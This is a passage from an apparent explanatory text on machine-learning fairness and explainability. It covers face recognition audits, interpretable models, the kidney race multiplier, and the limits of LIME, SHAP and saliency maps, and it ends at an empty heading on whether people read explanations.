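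These error rates are out of date, because all three companies had released new versions by August 2018. A repeat of the test found that the difference in error rate between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and no lighter-skinned men. Publicity seems to have done a good deal to reduce these disparities, at least at the companies that received it.

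Later audits examined face recognition, a different task in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. NIST, the US standards institute, found in 2019 that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training images as one possible source of such gaps, but attributes false positives mainly to similarity between faces, so better sampling might not remove every gap. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the disparities remain.

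The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search custody photographs. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, at a lower setting the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The bias continued even after it was known. Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer suspects. In 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. A year later, police inspectors still found an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

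### What the labels record

A label may be an earlier decision or somebody's opinion, though developers usually treat it as the truth. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, imagine a bank owner whose prejudice keeps minority applicants from getting loans. The bank never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid, so its files contain little evidence that they would. In other systems, the earlier decision is the label. Amsterdam, for example, took its labels from past investigations of welfare applicants.

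If a readable loan model counts a postcode heavily against applicants, a reviewer has grounds for suspicion. But the reviewer can't tell from the model whether the label "bad risk" stands for missed payments or a loan officer's hunch, because the same entries in the files would produce the same model either way. To find out, the reviewer has to ask the people who kept the files.

Alikhademi and colleagues accept that an explanation tool cannot determine how the data was collected, but say that one with access to the data could at least reveal imbalances. They checked four approaches, including the popular tool LIME, on records of criminal defendants. Two had some feature for showing imbalanced data, but none could identify faults from preprocessing (cleaning and reshaping data before training) or examine the effect of attributes a user had marked as sensitive. The researchers recorded only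 whether a feature existed, not how well it worked, and the tools may have improved since.

Labels can also carry the errors of the people who write them. If the observers who label faces for emotion recognition misread people from another culture, the model will learn the same errors, and a heat map will highlight the same brows and mouths that the observers looked at. Comparing labels from different observers could expose the problem, unless the dataset keeps only the majority's answer for each face. Sometimes even the meaning of a label is unclear. The companies studied in *Gender Shades* did not document whether "female" referred to gender identity or biological sex.

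### Consent, working conditions and datasheets

Fixing one fault in the data can introduce another. After the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs. The photographers had released them under Creative Commons licences, but the people involved had no real chance to agree to their use in face recognition. A model trained on this set might make fewer errors on darker-skinned women, so both an explanation and an outcome audit could count in its favour. Buolamwini and Gebru say that accountability should include consent and redress, which their *Gender Shades* study did not address.

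Training-point ranking comes closest to helping, because it can lead an auditor to a particular person's photograph, but it can't show whether that person agreed to the photograph being used. Bot Mutiny reports that UK police inspectors found custody images that forces should have deleted. Finding such images requires deletion rules and file records.

Low pay and long hours may lead workers to label data carelessly, and a check of the labels might then catch the errors. But people who spend their days labelling violent images for very little money can also do the job accurately, and then their mistreatment leaves no trace in the model.

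A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and answers standard questions about it, such as why its creators made it, whom it covers, how they collected and labelled it, whether the people in it consented and how much the workers earned. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues note that datasheets improve people's understanding of a system, but that researchers would rarely count them as explainable AI. They favour a broader definition that would include datasheets.

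Datasheets depend on the honesty of the people who fill them in, and recording a lack of consent does not remedy it. They also contain only what those people thought to mention. A datasheet for the pneumonia records could have included warnings that a heart rate of 0 might mean a normal one and that no field recorded treatment. It would have included a warning about asthma only if the person filling it in had already wondered how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

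## Models that are interpretable by design

The pneumonia team found the asthma rule because one of their models was simple enough to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument for insisting on such models for any decision that could do serious harm.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* by criticizing post-hoc explanations, which are usually simpler models that imitate the original. If the simpler model imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so an explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

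An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different variables. Age and criminal record correlate with race in all the datasets Rudin has used, so an imitation could use race to predict the scores of a race-blind risk tool fairly well. A defendant might then hear that the tool predicted an arrest because of race, when it had used age and past offences. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about the risk tool COMPAS.

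Opacity causes practical problems too. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see how it works may not realise this. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

Rudin's alternative for predicting arrest within two years is a model that a machine-learning algorithm found, and that fits in four lines:

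- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Rudin sees no obvious way for a company to profit from a model this simple, so she suggests a law against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

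The case against relying on imitations is strong. But the four-line model predicts arrest, as COMPAS does, and making a model easy to read does not make arrest a fair measure of reoffending.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, advises developers to prefer interpretable models whenever performance requirements allow. How often they do depends on how much less accurate the interpretable models are.

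Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

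Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a simple model can often do about as well as a complex one on noisy problems, where two cases with identical inputs can turn out differently, as two patients with the same records can. Noisy data usually allow many models that are about equally good, and a large enough set of good models is likely to include a simple one. The argument does not cover problems that aren't noisy, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks do best on images and language.

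A study of heart disease supports the claim. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to a US health survey. One was an explainable boosting machine, a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.843, and the best model's was 0.844. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that tend to arise only after a diagnosis, such as having had a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

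Results across many datasets are less favourable. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name. It compares models on 51 datasets that they chose by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for each loss. The table gives four entries from the October 2026 leaderboard, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error is than the model's own, averaged over datasets, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it.

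| Model | Elo rating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model for tables | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a boosted-tree model | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The ratings imply that the boosted trees would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 71% of datasets, and the foundation model would beat it on about 98%. A win can be tiny, so the last column is more informative. If the readable model's error is 0.150, room for improvement of 20.6% means the best method's error is 0.119. A reduction of that size might be worth having in cancer screening but not in a marketing campaign.

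Rudin's claim therefore holds for some important problems, but it isn't a safe assumption for a new one. Interpretable models trail boosted trees modestly on average and trail the newest foundation models by a wide margin. Rudin also wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems because they could not, which now looks too strong. It is sensible to train both kinds of model and compare them, as Rudin's weaker mandate would require.

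The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories.

### Reading one prediction

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give the form of an explainable boosting machine as:

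g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The inputs are x1 to xk, and b0 is a baseline. Each f is a curve that converts one input into points. The function g puts the prediction on a scale where points can be added; for a probability p, it is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The training algorithm cycles through the inputs, adjusting one curve at a time in many small steps.

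Suppose that a lender uses such a model to predict whether an applicant will default. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.0 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | 1 | +0.6 |
| Years in current job | 6 | −0.4 |
| Postcode | Eastern district | +0.2 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

Converting −0.7 back from log-odds gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. Without the postcode term, the total would be −0.9 and the probability 29%.

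This reading guarantees two things that a post-hoc explanation can't. The list is complete, so nothing else affected the prediction. The terms also work the same way for everyone. If the applicant's missed payments went from one to none, the score would change by exactly the difference between those two points on the curve, whatever the other inputs were.

Both guarantees are about the model's arithmetic. They don't show that missed payments cause defaults, that the lender recorded them correctly, or that default was the right thing to predict. In the pneumonia model, the term for asthma accurately described what the model computed, but using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous.

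Even the division of points between inputs can be arbitrary. If two inputs always have the same value, a developer could add any amount to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing any predictions. If the inputs are only similar, the developer still has some of this freedom. A small term for postcode may therefore mean that postcode matters little, or that most of its effect is counted in the term for a related input.

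Many of these models also include terms for pairs of inputs, f(xi, xj), which improve accuracy. These terms weaken the second guarantee, because the effect of one input can then depend on another. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pairwise surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know, and proposes a simpler shape that keeps accuracy close to that of the standard models.

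### Removing a protected attribute

Because discrimination law protects attributes such as race and sex, developers often leave them out of their models. If a model is readable, anyone can confirm that they were left out, but several other inputs can together act as a proxy for the missing attribute.

Suppose the lender's model has four such inputs, and each gives members of one ethnic group 0.2 points more on average. Any one of these terms would raise an applicant's risk from 20% to about 23%. A reviewer who looked at the terms one by one might reasonably pass them all. Together they add 0.8 points and raise the risk to 36%.

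The reviewer could find the pattern by adding up the points separately for each group, but would need to know who belongs to which group. The model does not contain that information, and the lender may never have recorded it. Even with it, the reviewer would have to decide whether the difference was unfair or reflected real differences in ability to repay.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested the effect of removing sex from their heart model. With a single threshold for everyone, the share of heart attacks the original model detected was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex, including its interactions with age and smoking, reduced the gap to 4.3 points. The model then also correctly cleared fewer of the people who had not had a heart attack, 64.8% instead of 67.9%.

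The researchers conclude that proxies account for most of the disparity, but their figures show that about a third remained. Some of that third may not come from proxies, since women's heart attacks may be harder to predict from these survey questions.

Using sex deliberately nearly closed the gap, which fell to 1.0 point when the researchers also set a separate baseline for men and women. An opaque boosted-tree model did almost as well, at 1.1 points, when they gave each sex its own threshold. The readable model made it easier to see where sex entered the calculation, but the repair did not depend on being able to read the model. Narrowing the gap also widened the difference between the sexes in the share of flagged people who really had had a heart attack, from 3.8 points to 7.0.

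### When a simpler rule is less fair

A simple model can do harm through what it leaves out as well as what it contains. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves a theorem about this for decisions like university admissions, where an institution scores applicants and admits them in order, starting with the highest score.

Their model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true quality depends only on their features, so two people with the same features are equally good whichever group they come from. Good features are rarer in D, in the sense that the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with every step up in quality. The theorem also assumes that every combination of features occurs in both groups and that no two averages are equal by coincidence.

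A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, as a short decision tree does, by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the others. It scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average quality, and at least one cell must contain people of different quality. Efficiency is the average quality of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D. According to the theorem, for every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well on both measures however many people the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some number of admissions.

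One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's illustrations is a college that stops reading essays. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Test | Essay | Quality | Applicants in A | Applicants in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 10 | 48 | 12 |
| Strong | Weak | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| Weak | Strong | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| Weak | Weak | 1 | 12 | 48 |

If the college looks only at the test, the 100 applicants with strong tests form the top cell. Their average quality is 7.6, and 28% of them come from group D. A college with 12 places has to choose among them at random, so it can expect the students it admits to have the same average quality and the same share from group D.

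The college could instead separate the 12 members of D with strong tests and strong essays from the rest of that cell and admit them first. With 12 places, the average quality is 10 and everyone admitted comes from D. With 50 places, the expected average quality rises from 7.6 to about 7.9, and the expected share from D rises from 28% to 38%. With 100 or more places, the two rules give the same results, so the new rule is never worse.

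The general proof uses the same method. It separates members of D who are better than their cell's average, or members of A who are worse, from the rest. Most of the proof shows that some separation of this kind is always possible, even when each mixed cell contains only one group.

A second theorem shows that simplifying a rule that ignores group membership can create an incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with strong tests, members of group A have an average quality of 8.0 and members of group D about 6.6, because fewer members of D have strong essays. When the college read essays, it had no reason to prefer group A, since group membership made no difference among people with the same test and essay. Once it stops reading them, it can admit better applicants on average by preferring group A.

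More complex models are not necessarily fairer. If the college read everything and ranked applicants by true quality, it would fill its 60 places with the 60 best, only 20% of whom come from D. The test-only rule would give D 28% of the places. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also use an example to make the point that a better rule exists but need not be the most complex one. In the college example, the better rule openly favours members of D, which the law may forbid.

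The theorem also assumes that true quality is known. A college that measured quality badly could improve its "efficiency" and still admit the wrong people. The theorem covers only one kind of simplicity, in which a rule groups different people together. An explainable boosting machine that keeps every input and gives each its own curve does not fit that definition, so the theorem does not show that such a model is unfair. The theorem applies more naturally to short rule lists like Rudin's.

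### The kidney equations

Doctors assess kidney disease by estimating how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. They usually work from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation that Andrew Levey and colleagues published in 2009 was:

estimated rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

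Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the equation is an additive model with its own term for race. Race was openly part of the calculation. An equation from 1999 already had a similar multiplier, and many laboratories printed two results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the equation gives a rate of 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is. In the United States, an adult who is not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the rate falls to 20. The man who is not Black therefore qualifies, while a Black man with the same blood result has to wait until his kidneys get worse. The multiplier could delay referral to a specialist in the same way. Kidney failure was already much more common among Black Americans than among white Americans.

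Supporters of the multiplier had evidence for it. In the studies used to build the equations, Black participants had a higher measured filtration rate on average than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level. Without the multiplier, the equation would make many Black patients look sicker than they were. Some would lose access to drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys, and others would be unable to donate a kidney to a relative.

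Critics replied that race is a social category and a poor proxy for whatever biological difference the studies had found. Researchers had often attributed that difference to greater muscle mass, on thin evidence. The multiplier also treated all Black patients alike, and it was unclear how to apply it to someone with one Black parent. Some errors were also more harmful than others, since a patient whose disease looks milder than it is may miss the chance of a transplant.

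Medical students and doctors campaigned against the multiplier, and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, dropped it in 2017. More hospitals followed in 2020, when protests over racial injustice drew attention to the use of race in medicine. That year the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which in September 2021 recommended a new equation that did not use race.

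Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared it with the old one in people whose filtration rate had been measured directly. The old equation overestimated the rate of Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. Simply deleting the multiplier led to an underestimate of 7.1. The new equation underestimates their rate by 3.6 and overestimates that of other participants by 3.9. Removing race from the formula therefore changed how the errors were distributed between the groups but did not remove the difference between them, and the task force had to judge which errors were more acceptable. The new equation gives both men in the example a rate of 19.7, so both qualify.

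Because the multiplier was readable, critics could quote it and work out its effect on a patient in a minute. It might have lasted longer if it had been hidden. But doctors had been able to read it for more than twenty years, and many of them thought it was right.

The new equation also did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to find the Black patients on their waiting lists whom the old formula had delayed and correct their waiting times. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 people had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging about two years each.

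## Explaining an opaque model after training

A deep neural network has no single term that critics could quote, as they quoted the race multiplier in the kidney equation. Some companies also keep even simple formulas secret. People who want to understand these models have to use post-hoc explanations, which Rudin says must be wrong in some cases. How much the errors matter depends on how the explanation method works and what it is used for.

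### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. To explain why a filter called an email spam, the software makes thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the filter on each copy. It then fits a short list of weighted words to the filter's outputs, giving most weight to the copies that are closest to the original. In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

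L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, x is the original case and z is an altered copy. The list z′ records which words the copy still contains. L is a squared error weighted by πx(z), which shrinks as z becomes less like x. Ω penalizes complexity and might rule out any explanation longer than ten words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to show which words each one used, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. They also describe cases where LIME must fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. If a model's output is highly non-linear even close to the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can at least report how well its simple model fits the original model near that input.

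### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the payment is the difference between the model's output for this person and a baseline output. Each input's share is the change in output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known:

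φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, and an applicant has high debt and a missed payment. If an input is unknown, it takes the value it has for a reference applicant with neither problem.

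| Known inputs | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High debt | 20% |
| Missed payment | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, each with a weight of 1/2:

- High debt: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20 points
- Missed payment: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30 points

The shares add up to 50 percentage points, the gap between 60% and the baseline of 10%. But 20 of those points arise only when both problems occur together. SHAP splits them equally between the two inputs by convention, since nothing in the model assigns them to either one.

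LIME could give different figures for the same applicant. If it put almost no weight on the reference applicant, who is least like this one, it would fit the other three rows exactly and score high debt at 30 and the missed payment at 40. Those are the right figures for an applicant who can fix only one of the two problems. The same simple model would predict a risk of −10% for someone with neither problem.

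Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values divide a prediction into one share per input while satisfying three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This proof doesn't make SHAP the one correct explanation, because none of the three properties ensures that a share predicts what will happen if a loan applicant pays off a debt.

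### Heat maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a heat map depends on what a model has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map at each step. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

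Maps of plain gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, passed, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer soon lost all correlation with the original map.

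The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. On a job applicant's face, an edge detector would pick out the brows, eyes and mouth, the same features most people would expect an emotion-recognition model to use.

Later work found problems with the tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of random noise easily scores well. They also found that guided backpropagation did better than several gradient methods on a different test, which hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The results conflict partly because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers discard a stretch of lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after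 randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task, and that both plain and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the tests.

If a saliency map changes when a model's layers are randomized, that is weak evidence that the map is faithful to the model. If the map stays the same when only some layers are randomized, the reason may be something other than unfaithfulness. That is harder to argue when every layer is randomized.

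### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about exact scores than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One described a loan denial where one method showed bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting against the denial.

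The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a neural network with seven inputs about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed better on which five inputs mattered most, but even two random rankings of seven inputs share 71% of their top five on average. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of a picture, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

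Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and SHAP gave different figures for the loan applicant because they measure different things, and Mattioli and colleagues argue that a decision almost never has a unique explanation. But users have to know what each method measures, and many apparently don't. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), and that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model is doing something strange. One participant noticed that a method called Gradient × Input had picked out only age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Participants chose that method in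 7% of disagreements, less often than any other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce users' confusion somewhat, but two explanations can agree and still both be misleading.

### The impossibility theorem

People often use SHAP to predict what a model would do if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP can fail to do better than guessing at this.

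Suppose two lenders' models use only the size of the loan. Both approve a reference loan of 4,000 with a probability of 80%, and a loan of 10,000 with a probability of 60%. SHAP gives loan size a score of −20 percentage points in both cases, so an applicant who wants 10,000 might decide to ask for a little less. At 9,500, the first model's probability rises to 62%, but the second's falls to 58%. The SHAP score depends only on the outputs at 4,000 and 10,000, but the applicant needs to know what happens just below 10,000.

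The theorem shows that such pairs of models always exist under these assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- The input can vary continuously around the person's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
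- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Suppose the user has some rule for deciding, from the score alone, whether a slightly larger loan would raise or lower the chance of approval. Let sensitivity be the rule's probability of being right about a model where it would raise the chance, and specificity its probability of being right about a model where it would lower it. Both refer to the worst case in the family. Then:

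specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who guesses, ignoring the score and saying "raise" 70% of the time, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the score can guarantee a higher total across all models in the family. It does not show how well SHAP performs on the models that people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that too, with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, both at telling whether raising an input would raise the output and at telling whether the input affected the output at all. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments were a harsh test because they treated every pixel as a separate input, and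 people rarely need to know what a single pixel does. The results on tables, which included credit approvals, are harder to dismiss.

Some narrower questions still have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. If a change to an input is small enough, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, the user can run the model again with the new value. The loan applicant's question would take a single run at 9,500. It is harder to test whether an image model is sensitive to a watermark of ten pixels. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

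*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions can fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of inputs together.

### What a zero for race means

The theorem implies that a score of zero does not show that a model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. That conclusion does not follow in general. Even an accurate score of zero would not show that the model is fair.

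Suppose a lender's model receives each applicant's race and district, but training has given race a weight of zero. Predicted risk is 10%, plus 20 percentage points for anyone in the eastern district, where 20% of racial group A and 80% of racial group B live. The average predicted risk is 14% for group A and 26% for group B.

For a linear model like this one, the common version of SHAP treats inputs as independent and multiplies each input's weight by the input's distance from its average. Race has no weight, so its score is zero for every applicant and the scores don't show the 12-point gap, though comparing the two groups' averages does.

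Lundberg and Lee's original definition does not assume independence. It uses the output one would expect given the known inputs, and knowing someone's race changes the odds that they live in the eastern district. For a member of group B who lives there, the expected outputs are 20% with nothing known, 26% with race known, and 30% with district known or with both known. The shares are:

- Race: ½ × (26 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 30) = 3 points
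- District: ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 26) = 7 points

Race therefore scores 0 in one version and 3 in the other, for the same model and the same person. The 0 is correct about the formula, which does not use race. The 3 reflects how well race predicts the model's output. Neither score helps to decide whether a lender should charge people for living in the eastern district.

Explanation tools could help by displaying group averages next to the scores, but Alikhademi and colleagues found little of this in the four approaches they checked. All four identified influential inputs, though only IBM's AI Explainability 360 could also assess whether a model was equally accurate for different groups. None showed how the choice of model had affected the results. IBM offers fairness checks in a separate companion toolkit, so part of the gap comes from how developers divide their software.

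The experiment also shows how easily people can misread an explanation. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict COMPAS scores and found that being under 25 and being African American had the most influence on a "high risk" label. This finding is about their imitation model, and a reader who applied it to COMPAS itself would make the mistake that Rudin describes.

### Whether explanations treat groups equally

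In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard are concerned with a different kind of unfairness. Two applicants might both get a loan, while the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They call explanations fair when, among people with the same relevant features, the distribution of explanations is the same in every group:

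P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

E is the explanation, X stands for the features relevant to the task, and A is the protected attribute.

They argue that observational data cannot establish this without causal assumptions. Each person in the data belongs to one group, so nobody can observe what explanation that person would have received as a member of another. This is a sound point about individuals, but the definition compares different people who share the same relevant features. An auditor could estimate both sides of the equation from ordinary records, given enough people from each group.

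The causal assumptions enter earlier, when someone decides what belongs in X. Popoola and Sheppard exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. To apply this rule to the eastern district, an auditor must decide whether living there is a real cause of default or mainly a sign of race, and the auditor can't determine this from a table of past loans alone. Popoola and Sheppard's conclusion therefore seems right, though for a somewhat different reason from the one they give.

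They also state a stronger result, that no method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its explanations are fair. They only sketch the proof, and the result does not cover auditors who can examine the model's internals. The survey also promotes their own work. It rates nine measures of fairness for completeness, and two of the three rated "strong" are theirs.

LIME and SHAP explanations may be less faithful to the model for people in minority groups, because the data contain fewer similar people to guide the approximation. An auditor could check this by measuring faithfulness separately for each group. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

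### Finding bugs

The best argument for these tools is that developers can use them to look for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

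The researchers then tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, and it was only 57.3% accurate. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original posts. A developer who went by the original test would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both usually chose the better one, though they were not experts in machine learning. Other workers improved the faulty classifier by marking words for deletion. Each improved classifier took three rounds of deletions, with new workers in each round, and just under 11 minutes of work in total.

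In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Snow is also easier to recognise than the faint signals that explanations failed to expose in the X-ray experiments.

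In the newsgroup case, the explanation could be useful without being completely faithful. It led the developers to suspect the header words, and they could test that suspicion by deleting the words, retraining the model and trying it on new pages. If they had been wrong, they would have lost a little time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other methods of debugging and validation. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, usually can't run the model again, and so has no way to check whether the explanation is right.

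## How people act on explanations

A doctor or recruiter usually has one case to decide and little time, unlike a developer looking for bugs. For an explanation to help them correct a model's error, they must read it, notice the error, and override the output. If half of users read the explanation, half of those notice the error, and half of those override the output, users correct only one error in eight.

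Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting outputs that are right. An explanation that only makes people more cautious, or more compliant, will reduce one error and increase the other.

### Whether people read explanations

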